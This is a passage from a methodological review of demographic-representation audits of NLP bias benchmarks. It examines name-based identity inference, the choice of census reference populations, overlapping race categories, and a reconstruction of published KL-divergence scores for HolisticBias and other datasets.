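The gender estimate is probably more accurate than the race estimate. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models that saw only the usernames and display names of 263 profiles on X inferred gender correctly about 94% of the time, but race only 69% of the time. They often confused Hispanic with White users. But gender is harder to infer in some naming traditions. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested tools on 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, many of which both men and women use. Genderize.io, which labelled the most names, agreed with the majority gender for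 70.4% of those it labelled.

Pipal and colleagues also tested race inference on voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. Among 17,998 White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, inference from surnames alone was correct about 63% of the time. The best tool, which used full names, was correct 78.5% of the time. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of them. On those same voters, the best full-name tool was correct 90.0% of the time, so Haiku's advantage came from leaving the harder names unlabelled.

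The errors have identifiable causes, and they affect some groups more than others:

- Black and White Americans share many surnames. As *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) points out, a classifier then depends on distinctive first names, which many Black people don't have.
- Many women take a husband's surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) reports that surname-based inference is less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women than for the men of those groups, and attributes much of the misclassification to married names.
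- Name lists are incomplete. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), the surname file from the 2020 US Census covers about 90% of the population. Among voters in North Carolina and Florida whose surname is missing from the file but whose first name is listed, 28% are Hispanic, compared with 10% of voters whose surname is included.

Such errors can distort a distribution even when overall accuracy is high. In a hypothetical set of prompts, 13.6% of the people named are Black, as in the reference. A tool misses 30% of them and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as Black. The observed Black share is then 0.7 × 13.6% + 0.1 × 86.4%, or 18.2%. The tool is right 87% of the time, but its count of Black people is a third too high, because a small error rate in a large group produces many false matches.

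The auditor can undo the distortion if both error rates are known, but overall accuracy isn't enough. Subtracting the false-match rate from the observed share and dividing by 1 minus the two error rates gives (0.182 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1), or about 13.7%, which matches the original 13.6% apart from rounding. Zhang and colleagues report no error rates with the RealToxicityPrompts scores, so it's hard to say how much of the apparent excess of Black prompts is real. The error could go in either direction. Pipal and colleagues cite earlier research in which a standard method undercounted Black people by about 19%.

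Counting identities by name also misses those that the text states outright. For example, one prompt in RealToxicityPrompts discusses arrest figures for Black people but contains no personal name. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) notes that name-based gender tools return only two genders, so a count based on them can't include non-binary people.

### People mentioned and people writing

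Zhang and colleagues describe their result for RealToxicityPrompts as an excess of "male-authored prompts" and a shortage of "female voices". They conclude that the prompts reflect the demographics of Reddit, which they describe as young, male and disproportionately Black and Asian. But their method finds names inside the prompts, and these usually belong to the people the text is about. In one prompt, a man named Ball tells USA Today that he would have beaten Michael Jordan one-on-one. The prompt names Ball and Jordan, but its author is presumably a sports reporter.

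The link to Reddit's users is also indirect. The prompts come from OpenWebText, which, as Nangia and colleagues explain, consists of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Reddit users influenced which pages entered the corpus but did not necessarily write them. A count of names can support the claim that RealToxicityPrompts mentions more men than women, but a claim about who wrote the text would need information about the writers.

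### Looking people up

An auditor can identify the person named in a prompt instead of guessing from the name. Entity linking matches each person, place or event in a text with its entry in a database, which may record properties such as gender or religion. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, used the Wikidata database to examine 20 benchmarks. These benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, not bias, but counting the identities in them poses the same problem. Where a benchmark already linked its questions to Wikipedia articles, the researchers followed the links. For the others, they used an entity-linking model called ReFinED.

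All the benchmarks based on Wikipedia had prominent gender gaps in favour of men. Two commonsense benchmarks, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, were the most balanced. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data. Of the places named in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the figures were 31% and 15%.

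Kraft and colleagues don't compare these shares with a population or calculate a divergence. They define a biased benchmark as one with a statistical skew that corresponds to existing inequalities of power. They had hoped to test whether the benchmarks' content reflects the demographics of the people who made them, but 17 of the 29 benchmark papers that involved human annotators gave no demographic information about the annotators.

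Entity linking works best for famous people, and even their records are often incomplete. In HotpotQA, the researchers identified 22,189 entities and found a gender for 6,027 of them but a religion for only 541. The religious distribution describes a small minority of the entities, perhaps those whose religion is most notable.

Entity linking works less well for invented characters. In CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, it produced only 28 male and 5 female entities. Kraft and colleagues therefore also ran a keyword search, which found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Both methods found a large male majority. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, linking found 480 real people, and several of the ten most common occupations among the men were athletic. Most characters in such problems are invented and have only a first name,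 so the linker may have matched a boy called Jordan to a famous athlete. After such a match, the recorded gender would often still be right, but the occupation would be meaningless.

### What an audit should disclose

A reader can judge a dataset distribution only if the auditor explains how the count was made. Four details are essential:

- The unit, including the treatment of items that mention several groups, mention none, or repeat the same group.
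- The complete word or name lists, and the matching code if possible. "He, she, man, woman, etc." isn't enough to reproduce a count.
- The share of items matched, separately for each axis. With this figure, readers can calculate best and worst cases like those for SNLI.
- The error rate for each group, measured against labels that people assigned by hand to a sample of the items.

Pipal and colleagues offer a useful format for the last two. They report *coverage* (the share of names that receive a label), *conditional accuracy* (the share of those labels that are correct) and *total accuracy* (the product of the two). For Haiku on the North Carolina voters, these were 50.5%, 89.3% and 45.1%, so conditional accuracy alone would greatly overstate the tool's performance.

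The hand-labelled sample doesn't have to be very large, but a simple random sample may contain too few people from small groups. If a benchmark matched the US reference, only about 13 of 200 randomly chosen items would concern Asian people. It is better to draw a fixed number of items from each category the tool assigned, plus some unmatched items, and then weight the results by category size. The sample should come from the benchmark itself, because a tool's error rates for registered voters may be quite different from those for the athletes, politicians and fictional characters who appear in prompts.

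## Choosing the reference population

After counting the identities, the auditor needs a reference distribution to compare them with. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac et al., 2025) distinguishes *empirical* references, which researchers estimate from real-world data, from *ideal* references, which people set as a target. An auditor who wants an empirical reference has at least six populations to choose from.

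| Population | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Residents of a country | Do the prompts mention groups in proportion to their numbers in society? |
| The labour force | Do they mention groups, or jobs, in proportion to the people at work? |
| Survey respondents | Do they match how people describe themselves, for example by religion? |
| The model's users | Do they concern the groups whose members use the model? |
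| People the users ask about | Do they concern the groups that the model's answers affect? |
| The source text | Did the benchmark's makers change the mix in the text they drew on? |

Survey respondents usually stand in for residents on identity axes that the census doesn't cover. A model's users can be quite different from the people they ask about. If a hospital has a model summarise job applications, the users are a few recruiters, but the applicants lose out if the model is biased. The applicants are therefore the better reference population, and the hospital may have each group's share of applicants in its own records.

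The reference population for a general chatbot is harder to measure because accounts don't usually record race or religion. The figures have to come from surveys that ask people about themselves and the chatbots they use. The auditor must also decide whether to count users or conversations. If women were 40% of a chatbot's users but had half of the conversations, either figure could serve as the reference.

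The share of men varies widely with the choice of reference population. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's table *United States*, women are 50.9% of residents, so men are 49.1%. In the same table, 63.0% of all people aged 16 and over are in the civilian labour force, compared with 58.8% of women in that age group. If women are also 50.9% of that age group, they make up 0.509 × 58.8/63.0, or 47.5%, of the labour force, and men make up 52.5%. In Wikipedia biographies, the reference that Zhang and colleagues use for GAP, the male share is 75%.

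| Reference | Male share | BOLD (64% male) | GAP (49.9% male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US residents | 49.1% | 0.045 | 0.0001 |
| US labour force | 52.5% | 0.027 | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia biographies | 75% | 0.030 | 0.145 |

GAP matches the resident population almost exactly but differs greatly from its source text. BOLD has too many men compared with the first two references and too few compared with the third.

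### Where the US figures come from

Zhang and colleagues credit most of their US shares to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes employment figures, but many of these shares seem to come from elsewhere.

Their usual five-way race reference, which is 58.9% White and 19.1% Hispanic, very probably comes from Census Bureau estimates of the resident population in about 2022. Data USA's *United States*, a profile on a website that republishes official statistics, gives the same 58.9% for non-Hispanic White residents in 2022. The Hispanic share fits that date too, since Fortune (2025) reports 18.7% in the 2020 Census and 19.4% in 2023. The Census Bureau's table of estimates also lists the same mixture of groups: White people who aren't Hispanic, everyone who is "Black alone" or "Asian alone", and Hispanic people of any race.

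BOLD has a different race reference, with 57.8% White and 18.7% Hispanic, both from the 2020 Census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) reports the same Hispanic share but gives 61.6% for "White alone", which includes people who are both White and Hispanic. They make up 3.8% of the population in a census table from SEWRPC, a regional planning commission in Wisconsin, and subtracting them leaves 57.8%.

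The gender reference, 51.2% male, is more puzzling because it is about two points too high for residents and about one point too low for the labour force. Zhang and colleagues usually credit it to the BLS, but for HONEST they call the same split "U.S. census estimates", which would make men the majority of the population. They may have swapped the labels, since 51.2% is close to the female share of adults (50.9%) in a census table from the data company ProximityOne.

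Labour statistics are an unlikely source for the other axes:

- **Religion.** The BLS's monthly household survey doesn't ask about religion. In their analysis of StereoSet, Zhang and colleagues credit religion to a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, and the 63% Christian share is almost certainly Pew's.
- **Sexual orientation.** The 7.2% for LGBTQ+ people is probably from the polling company Gallup, which asks adults how they identify.
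- **Nationality.** Zhang and colleagues describe 14.1% as the foreign-born share of the labour force. The Census Bureau gives exactly this percentage for all residents in 2020–2024.

The mistaken credits matter because they hide that the population changes from one axis to the next. The race figures cover residents of all ages, while those for religion and sexual orientation cover only adults. Zhang and colleagues say they chose labour-force figures for RealToxicityPrompts because Reddit users are mostly of working age. That is reasonable, but the race shares they used include children and retired people.

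### Overlapping race categories

The KL divergence requires each person to belong to exactly one category, with shares that add up to 100%. The shares in the race reference add up to 100% only because the last one is 100% minus the other four. The Census Bureau's estimates treat Hispanic origin separately from race, so a Hispanic person can also appear under "Black alone" or "Asian alone". A revised federal standard combines the questions on race and Hispanic origin.

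In the current estimates, for July 2025, 72.3% of the population is "White alone" and 56.1% is White and not Hispanic, so 16.2% is both White and Hispanic. Hispanic people make up 20.5% in total, which leaves 4.3% who are Hispanic and belong to another race or to several. An auditor who takes the Black, Asian and Hispanic rows from the table counts many of this last group twice.

The double counting shrinks the residual category. The four named groups now total 97.0%, leaving 3.0% for everyone else, but the rows for American Indians and Alaska Natives (2.1%), Pacific Islanders (0.3%) and people of two or more races (4.9%) total 7.3%. The difference is the same 4.3%. The 2.1% residual in Zhang and colleagues' reference must also be a leftover of this kind, not the share of any actual group.

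This problem affects multiracial people most. In ProximityOne's table of 2022 data, 12.5% of the population reports two or more races. This share is far higher than in the estimates because the Census Bureau processes answers differently in its surveys. Many of these people are Hispanic, so the reference has a category for them. The others are in the 2.1%, along with all non-Hispanic Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders.

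Data USA's 2022 figures exclude Hispanic people from the Black share (12.1%) and the Asian share (5.7%), which allows a rough correction. If the Hispanic share stays at 19.1%, the residual doubles to 4.2%.

| | Published reference | Overlap removed | Estimates for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 58.9% | 58.9% | 56.1% |
| Black | 13.6% | 12.1% | 13.5% |
| Asian | 6.3% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
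| Hispanic | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Residual | 2.1% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HolisticBias score | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.783 |
| RealToxicityPrompts score | 0.273 | 0.322 | 0.276 |

Removing the overlap lowers the HolisticBias score by a quarter, because 37.3% of its race items are in the residual category. It raises the RealToxicityPrompts score by almost a fifth, because the excess of Black and Asian names is larger relative to the smaller shares. The last column still includes the overlap, and demographic change doesn't account for all of its differences from the first column. The 2025 series is the first to build the full race detail of the 2020 Census into its starting figures, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

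Using real labour statistics wouldn't avoid the problem of overlapping categories. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared BLS data with more than 1.5 million fictional workers that four language models generated for 41 US occupations. They note that the BLS race categories aren't mutually exclusive, so the shares can total more than 100%. Their main comparison takes one group at a time, which works even when groups overlap. Among the generated workers, the White share was 31 percentage points below the BLS figure and the Hispanic share was 17 points above it. An auditor who has only overlapping figures can report differences like these, but needs mutually exclusive categories that cover everyone to calculate a KL divergence.

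### The Indigenous share in BBQ

The 5% population share in Zhang and colleagues' BBQ example is too high. In the 2020 Census, 9.7 million people, or 2.9% of the population of 331.4 million, identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or in combination with another race. This count comes from Census Bureau text on the website Mixed Race Studies. Adding all 1.6 million Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders brings the share to 3.4% at most. If only people who report a single race are counted, American Indians and Alaska Natives make up 2.1% of the population in the 2025 estimates.

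The benchmark's own figure, under 2%, is hard to check because Zhang and colleagues give no count. Their analysis of the benchmark covers only the toxicity of its questions about age. They also don't specify the denominator, which matters because BBQ has more than 58,000 examples on nine axes. If a ninth of the examples concerned race, 2% of the whole benchmark would be 18% of the race examples, and Indigenous people would be heavily over-represented.

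If the 2% is right and refers to race examples, lowering the reference from 5% to 2.9% reduces the score from 0.012 nats to 0.0016, and lowering it to 2.1% reduces the score to practically zero. The example therefore doesn't show that BBQ under-represents Indigenous people.

### Occupations in WinoBias

For an axis of occupations, the labour force is the natural reference, since people without a job cannot be placed on it. Each of the forty occupations in WinoBias makes up 2.5% of the dataset, while in the reference, teachers make up 6.9%, and managers, salespersons, cashiers and nurses 5.17% each.

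This reference can't be the whole labour force. When every category has the same share of the dataset, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the geometric mean of the reference shares. The published score of 0.1603 nats therefore implies a geometric mean of 2.13%. The ordinary mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the forty shares must add up to at least 40 × 2.13%, or 85%. Forty job titles that include sheriff, librarian and hairdresser can't plausibly cover 85% of American workers. Zhang and colleagues must have left out most or all of the other jobs and rescaled the rest.

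To the precision given, the published shares of 6.9% and 5.17% equal 4/58 and 3/58, which suggests that they rounded employment to whole millions and that the total was 58 million. The Census Bureau counts about 140 million employees at US employers in 2023. If the total was 58 million, a reference population that included all of these jobs would raise the score by ln(140/58), or 0.88, to about 1.04.

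Restricting the reference population to the forty occupations in WinoBias shows whether they are in proportion to one another. Using the full labour market also penalises WinoBias for the jobs it omits. The restricted reference seems fairer because WinoBias was not designed to cover the whole labour market, provided the auditor discloses the restriction.

Occupation can also determine the reference for another axis. If a prompt describes a nurse, the relevant gender split is that of nurses. Van der Linden and colleagues compare the invented workers in each occupation with the BLS shares for the same occupation. The BLS tables they used don't cover non-binary people or combinations such as Black women, so they couldn't check the models' output for either.

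### StereoSet and the mixing of axes

For StereoSet, Zhang and colleagues compare the shares of four whole axes. Race accounts for 46.3% of the items, profession for 38.0%, gender for 11.9% and religion for 3.8%. They say religion "should account for roughly 30.5%" and gender for 24.6%, and they report a score of 0.2413.

No census could show that 24.6% of people belong to "gender" and 30.5% to "religion", because everyone has a race and a gender, and most people also have a religion or a profession. How much of a benchmark should concern each axis is a sensible question, but the answer would have to come from something like the frequency or severity of each kind of harm.

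Zhang and colleagues mention "demographic normalizations" without giving the calculation. The ratio of the two shares (30.5 to 24.6) is the same as the ratio of 63 to 50.8. Christians are 63% of the population in their other comparisons, and women are 50.8% in the U.S. Census Bureau's *QuickFacts United States* (2022), so they may have taken one prominent percentage from each of the four axes and rescaled them to add up to 100%. If so, the religion target depends on the size of the Christian majority. Using the non-Christian share instead would have made the target much smaller, though that choice has nothing to do with how much religious bias a benchmark should test.

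The score is also inconsistent with the listed shares. The reference shares for race and profession are missing, but together they must be 44.9%, against 84.3% of the items. Because merging never raises the score, treating race and profession as one category gives a minimum for the true value:

0.119 × ln(0.119/0.246) + 0.038 × ln(0.038/0.305) + 0.843 × ln(0.843/0.449) = 0.365 nats

The published score of 0.2413 is below this minimum. Measuring in bits would raise the minimum to 0.53, but base-10 logarithms would lower it to 0.16. A different base could therefore explain the score, though Zhang and colleagues don't mention one.

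Comparing identities within one axis avoids the category error. Zhang and colleagues report that 45% of StereoSet's race items concern Black people and 28% White people, with the rest divided among Hispanic, Asian and Native identities. The score against their usual race reference is 0.33 nats when these last three groups are merged, and listing them separately could only raise it. Most of the 0.33 nats comes from the share of items about Black people, which is more than three times their share of the population.

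### Definitions of disability

A reference figure can also change with the definition of the group. For CrowS-Pairs, Zhang and colleagues take 22.1% of the population to be disabled. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, gives a much lower figure. Its results for 2018–2022 appear in the Maryland Department of Planning's *Selected Social Characteristics*, and the counts there also allow a calculation for older people and for all adults:

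| Age group | Share with a disability |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 4.5% |
| 18 to 64 | 10.5% |
| 65 and over | 33.3% |
| All adults | 15.3% |
| All ages | 12.9% |

All of these figures come from the same survey answers. The Census Bureau's main table of national statistics gives a disability rate only for people under 65, 9.3% for 2020–2024. An auditor who applied it to the whole population would leave out the age group with the highest rate. The survey results in the table also exclude people in institutions such as nursing homes, where disability is common.

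None of the age groups has a share of 22.1%, so that figure probably reflects a broader definition. The American Community Survey counts people as disabled if they report serious difficulty with activities such as hearing, seeing, walking or dressing. A survey that counts any long-term condition that limits daily life will usually find more disabled people. Definitions can also change within the same survey. The Census Bureau introduced new disability questions in 2008, according to data notes from WPCOG, a regional council in North Carolina.

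The auditor could nearly triple the CrowS-Pairs score by changing only the reference population. With the disabled share of the dataset fixed at 50%, the score is 0.19 nats against a reference share of 22.1%, 0.40 against 12.9%, and 0.54 against 9.3%.

The best definition of disability is one that fits the benchmark's descriptors. Terms such as "Deaf" and "wheelchair user" correspond fairly well to survey questions about hearing and walking. If a benchmark also mentions depression or chronic pain, the survey must count people with those conditions, or the reference figure will be too low.

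## Mapping descriptors onto census categories

The mapping is a function that sends each descriptor on an axis to a named category of the reference distribution, to the residual category "Other", or to "dropped". If n_d is the number of prompts that contain descriptor d, the dataset share of category a is

P_D(a) = (sum of n_d over the descriptors sent to a) / (sum of n_d over all descriptors that aren't dropped)

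Dropping a descriptor removes its prompts from the calculation, while mapping it to "Other" keeps them in the denominator and so lowers the share of every named category. "Other" is therefore the right choice only if the reference's residual category includes the people the descriptor names. If the reference has no information about them, the auditor should drop the descriptor and report how many prompts this excludes.

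### Descriptors that don't fit

Some descriptors have two possible homes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their mapping with "Afro-Latine", which they apparently send to Black. An Afro-Latine person is both Black and Hispanic, so the answer depends on how the reference treats people who are both. If it counts Hispanic people of any race as Hispanic and removes them from the other groups, "Afro-Latine" belongs under Hispanic. (The list of descriptors that Smith and colleagues published doesn't contain "Afro-Latine", so the example may come from another version of HolisticBias or may only be an illustration.)

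"Jewish" can belong to two axes, religion and ethnicity. On the religion axis, it maps to "non-Christian". On the race axis, an auditor using US figures has to drop it because the federal race categories don't include Jewish people as a group. The religious mapping is also incomplete, since 27% of Jewish adults in the United States didn't identify with the Jewish religion in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey.

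*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023), which translates part of HolisticBias into 50 languages, shows that the original dataset lists "queer" on two axes, gender and sexual orientation. This causes no double counting as long as each axis has its own score, but the prompt totals for the axes can add up to more than the number of distinct prompts.

The benchmark's axes can also separate descriptors that the census groups together. HolisticBias lists "Dominican" and "Salvadoran" under nationality, but US statistics count people of Dominican or Salvadoran origin as Hispanic, so an auditor who reads only the race axis will miss these descriptors.

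Other descriptors fit a category easily but lose detail. Mapping "Buddhist" to "non-Christian" is correct, but it loses the distinction between Buddhists, Sikhs and atheists. For borderline cases, the auditor should follow the classification used in the reference data. Pew counts Mormons as Christians but Unitarians as members of other faiths, so a mapping to Pew's figures should do the same, even if the auditor would classify them differently.

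Finally, some descriptors don't fit any census category. "Cisgender" describes most people, but it doesn't indicate whether they are male or female. Coding it as "Other" would wrongly present cisgender people as a third gender missing from the census.

### Thirty-two descriptors out of nearly 600

HolisticBias contains 472,991 sentences in the version that Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, which matches the figure of about 472,000 that Zhang and colleagues give. To compare these sentences with population figures, Zhang and colleagues wrote "semantic mapping dictionaries" for race, religion, gender and sexual orientation. The dictionaries placed 14,346 prompts on the religion axis, 8,550 on race and 1,594 on gender, for a total of 24,490, or about 5% of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues give no count or score for sexual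 orientation, and they used a uniform target for axes such as ability and age.

The survey doesn't print the dictionaries, but the structure of HolisticBias lets us work out how many descriptors they contained. The dataset has 26 sentence templates and 30 nouns, so a descriptor that goes with every noun in every template produces 26 × 30 = 780 sentences. A descriptor can also replace the noun, as in "I am disabled." Seventeen of the templates are singular, so one such sentence for each would bring the total to 797.

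That number fits the published counts exactly. The gender total is 2 × 797 and the religion total is 18 × 797. The published religion shares, 44.4% and 55.6%, are 8/18 and 10/18.

The race total of 8,550 prompts isn't a multiple of 797, but it fits if two of the descriptors are each used with nouns of only one gender. The White and Black shares each correspond to two descriptors, the Asian share to one and the "Other" share to four. These nine account for 7,173 prompts and leave 1,377 for the Hispanic category. Of the 30 nouns, 10 are female and 11 are male, so a descriptor used only with female nouns would have 26 × 10 + 17 = 277 prompts, and one used only with male nouns would have 303. These two and one ordinary descriptor add up to 277 + 303 + 797 = 1,377. The two restricted descriptors are almost certainly "Latina" and "Latino".

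| Axis | Prompts | Descriptors | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 14,346 | 18 | 8 Christian, 10 non-Christian |
| Race | 8,550 | 12 | 2 White, 2 Black, 1 Asian, 3 Hispanic, 4 Other |
| Gender | 1,594 | 2 | 1 male, 1 female |

The three scores for HolisticBias therefore depend on 32 descriptors.

### The gender score compares two words

With one descriptor for each sex, the dataset distribution is 50% male and 50% female, and the score against the US reference is 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues conclude that HolisticBias "achieves excellent representativeness in gender". But the gender axis has many more than two descriptors. Costa-jussà and colleagues selected thirteen of them for translation, including "agender", "genderfluid", "genderqueer", "intersex", "trans" and "cisgender".

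The counts don't show which two descriptors the dictionary kept. "Male" and "female" would be the natural choice, but to total 797 prompts each, they would also have to appear with nouns such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". "Trans masc" and "trans femme" would fit the total equally well. Either way, at least eleven of the thirteen translated descriptors had no effect on the score.

The reference has only male and female categories, so dropping descriptors that fit neither is understandable, but the score then covers only the descriptors that remain. Suppose the auditor had kept one more descriptor, "genderfluid", and used a reference with a third category that held 1% of the population. Each category would have a third of the prompts, and the score would rise from 0.0003 to 0.91, nearly as high as the score for race.

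The audit shows only that the two descriptors it kept are balanced, which would be true of almost any template benchmark if an auditor removed all but one term for each sex. It would also be wrong to treat 0.91 as the true score and call HolisticBias unrepresentative on gender, because a benchmark designed to include people whom other datasets leave out will have a large excess of them by this measure.

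### How "Other" produces the race score

On race, the audit kept descriptors outside the main categories, and they dominate the result. The terms below use the reconstructed counts.

| Category | HolisticBias | Reference | Term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18.6% | 58.9% | −0.2145 |
| Black | 18.6% | 13.6% | 0.0588 |
| Asian | 9.3% | 6.3% | 0.0365 |
| Hispanic | 16.1% | 19.1% | −0.0275 |
| Other | 37.3% | 2.1% | 1.0726 |
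| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.9260 |

The total matches the published score. The "Other" term is larger than the total, but it doesn't fairly measure that category's contribution, because a larger "Other" category also shrinks the shares of the named groups. The *chain rule* for the KL divergence separates the two effects by splitting a score into a comparison between blocks of categories and a comparison within each block, weighted by that block's share of the dataset.

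Take "Other" as one block and the four named groups as the second. The comparison between blocks is

0.373 × ln(0.373 / 0.021) + 0.627 × ln(0.627 / 0.979) = 0.793 nats

Within the named block, the shares become 29.7% White, 29.7% Black, 14.9% Asian and 25.7% Hispanic, against 60.2%, 13.9%, 6.4% and 19.5% in the reference. Their KL divergence is 0.212. This block holds 62.7% of the prompts, so it adds 0.627 × 0.212 = 0.133 to the score. The size of "Other" adds the remaining 0.793, about 86% of the total of 0.926.

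Removing "Other" from both distributions therefore gives HolisticBias a score of 0.212. This hardly changes the score of RealToxicityPrompts, which goes from 0.273 to 0.272. HolisticBias is much further than RealToxicityPrompts from the US population when the comparison includes "Other", but closer when it covers only the four named groups. Zhang and colleagues also mention the shortage of White identities in HolisticBias, which appears in both comparisons. Even among the four named groups, White people have less than half their expected share.

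A template benchmark is almost certain to score high when the residual category is this small. HolisticBias would need 115 "Other" prompts alongside those from the eight named descriptors for the category to make up exactly 2.1% of its race prompts, but a single ordinary descriptor produces 797. Even one such descriptor in "Other" would give a score of 0.32, compared with 0.23 if the dataset had none and the reference stayed the same.

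### Why merging categories never raises the score

The chain rule also shows what happens when an auditor combines two categories. Call their dataset shares p₁ and p₂ and their reference shares q₁ and q₂. Before the merger, they contribute

p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂)

After the merger, the two categories together contribute (p₁ + p₂) ln[(p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂)]. Their contribution before the merger equals this plus (p₁ + p₂) times another KL divergence, which compares how the dataset and the reference divide the merged group between its two parts. A KL divergence is never negative, so the merger can't raise the score, and it leaves the score unchanged only if the dataset and the reference divide the group in the same proportions.

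Merging categories can obscure large differences between groups, as it does for religion. HolisticBias scores 0.071 with two categories, Christian and non-Christian, but the non-Christian category combines people who have very little in common. In Pew's 2021 figures, 63% of US adults are Christian, 29% have no religious affiliation, 6% belong to other faiths, and the small remainder did not answer. Nearly five in six non-Christians in the reference are therefore unaffiliated.

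The three-category score depends on how many of the ten non-Christian descriptors refer to unaffiliated people, such as atheists. The table divides the 37% non-Christian share in Pew's ratio of 29 to 6.

| Descriptors for unaffiliated people | Descriptors for other faiths | Score with three categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.07 |

The low score of 0.071 is a fair description only if about eight of the ten refer to people without a religion. That seems unlikely for HolisticBias. The translated subset has twelve religion descriptors, including "Sikh", "Shintoist", "Wiccan" and "Zoroastrian", and none of them means having no religion. The subset isn't a random sample of the list, so this is only weak evidence about the proportions, but it suggests that the benchmark has too many prompts about small faiths and too few about the unaffiliated.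 Comparing Christians with everyone else can't reveal that imbalance.

Coarse categories make some doubtful assignments harmless. An auditor who uses only "Christian" and "non-Christian" doesn't need to decide whether a Jewish person who has no religion belongs with other faiths or with the unaffiliated, because both groups are non-Christian.

Dropping descriptors works differently from merging them and can raise or lower the score. If the religion dictionary had omitted two of its non-Christian descriptors, the split would have been 8 to 8 and the score 0.035. Omitting two Christian descriptors instead would have raised the score to 0.133.

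Some omissions of this kind probably occurred. Nine of the translated descriptors name faiths that an auditor would normally put outside Christianity: "Bahá'í", "Confucianist", "Hasidic", "Rastafarian", "Shintoist", "Sikh", "Spiritualist", "Wiccan" and "Zoroastrian". "Buddhist" and "Jewish", which Zhang and colleagues mention, bring the number to eleven. The dictionary mapped only ten descriptors to non-Christian, so at least one must have been dropped or mapped to Christian, and the full list of descriptors is longer than these eleven.

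### What the "Other" descriptors could be

Zhang and colleagues describe the "Other" category for race as ambiguous and don't list its contents. The published counts show that it holds four ordinary descriptors, and the wording of HolisticBias provides more candidates than that:

- "Native American", "American Indian", "Indigenous" and "Aboriginal", none of which belongs to the four named groups;
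- "Middle Eastern" and "Arabic", which Smith and colleagues put with the White descriptors.

If the four were the Indigenous terms, they wouldn't be ambiguous in the ordinary sense. Native Americans are a well-defined group in US statistics and are in "Other" only because the reference has no separate category for them. "Aboriginal" is harder to classify because it often refers to Indigenous Australians, and no US race category was designed for them.

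Smith and colleagues based their race groupings on the 2020 Census, which treated people of Middle Eastern origin as White. The audit can't have followed those groupings in full, because White would then have at least three descriptors ("Middle Eastern", "Arabic" and a word for White people), and it has only two. The dictionary must have dropped at least one of the two Middle Eastern terms or assigned it to another category, perhaps "Other".

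The choice of category can change the score substantially because the reference comes from the Census Bureau, which counts people from the Middle East as White. Suppose "Middle Eastern" and "Arabic" are two of the four descriptors that the audit places in "Other". Moving one of them to White would lower the score from 0.926 to 0.584, and moving both would lower it to 0.304, so inconsistent definitions would account for two thirds of the published score.

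The counts can't show whether this happened. Four Indigenous descriptors would produce the same 37.3% as a mixture that includes terms for multiracial people. The score could be anything from correct to a serious overestimate, which is a good reason to publish the dictionary.

### Federal categories for race and ethnicity

The official treatment of Middle Eastern people is changing. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories that US federal agencies use. Its 1997 standard has five minimum categories for race:

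- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Asian
- Black or African American
- Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander
- White

A separate question covers whether the person is Hispanic or Latino. People can choose more than one race. The definition of White includes people with origins in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

In March 2024, OMB replaced the separate race and ethnicity questions with a single one about "race and/or ethnicity". It has seven options, made up of the five older groups, Hispanic or Latino, and a new category, Middle Eastern or North African. People can still choose as many as apply. Agencies also have to collect more detailed origins, such as Lebanese or Salvadoran, unless they have a good reason not to.

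The combined question removes one source of overlap by listing Hispanic origin alongside the race categories, but people can still choose more than one category. If someone who is Afro-Latine ticks both Black and Hispanic, an agency can count them in both groups, list the combination separately, or put everyone with several answers in one multiracial and multiethnic category. Only the last two methods give the mutually exclusive shares that a KL divergence needs. Under the third method, "Afro-Latine" would map to the multiracial and multiethnic category instead of Black or Hispanic.

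Adoption of the newer standard is slow. OMB first gave agencies until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025 it extended the deadline by six months, and that December its chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said the Trump administration was reviewing the revision. The Census Bureau's population estimates for July 2025 still use the older structure. An auditor who uses them in 2026 should map "Middle Eastern" to White, even though the newer standard has a category for it.

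The choice of standard affects the score as well as the labels. Assume again that "Other" contains "Middle Eastern", "Arabic" and two Indigenous terms. In the 2020 Census, about 3.5 million people, or about 1.1% of the population, reported a Middle Eastern or North African origin, alone or with other origins. Moving this 1.1% out of the White share gives an approximate reference for the new category.

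| Treatment of "Middle Eastern" and "Arabic" | Score |
|---|---|
| "Other" in the dataset, White in the reference | 0.93 |
| White in both (1997 standard) | 0.30 |
| A separate category in both (2024 standard) | 0.79 |

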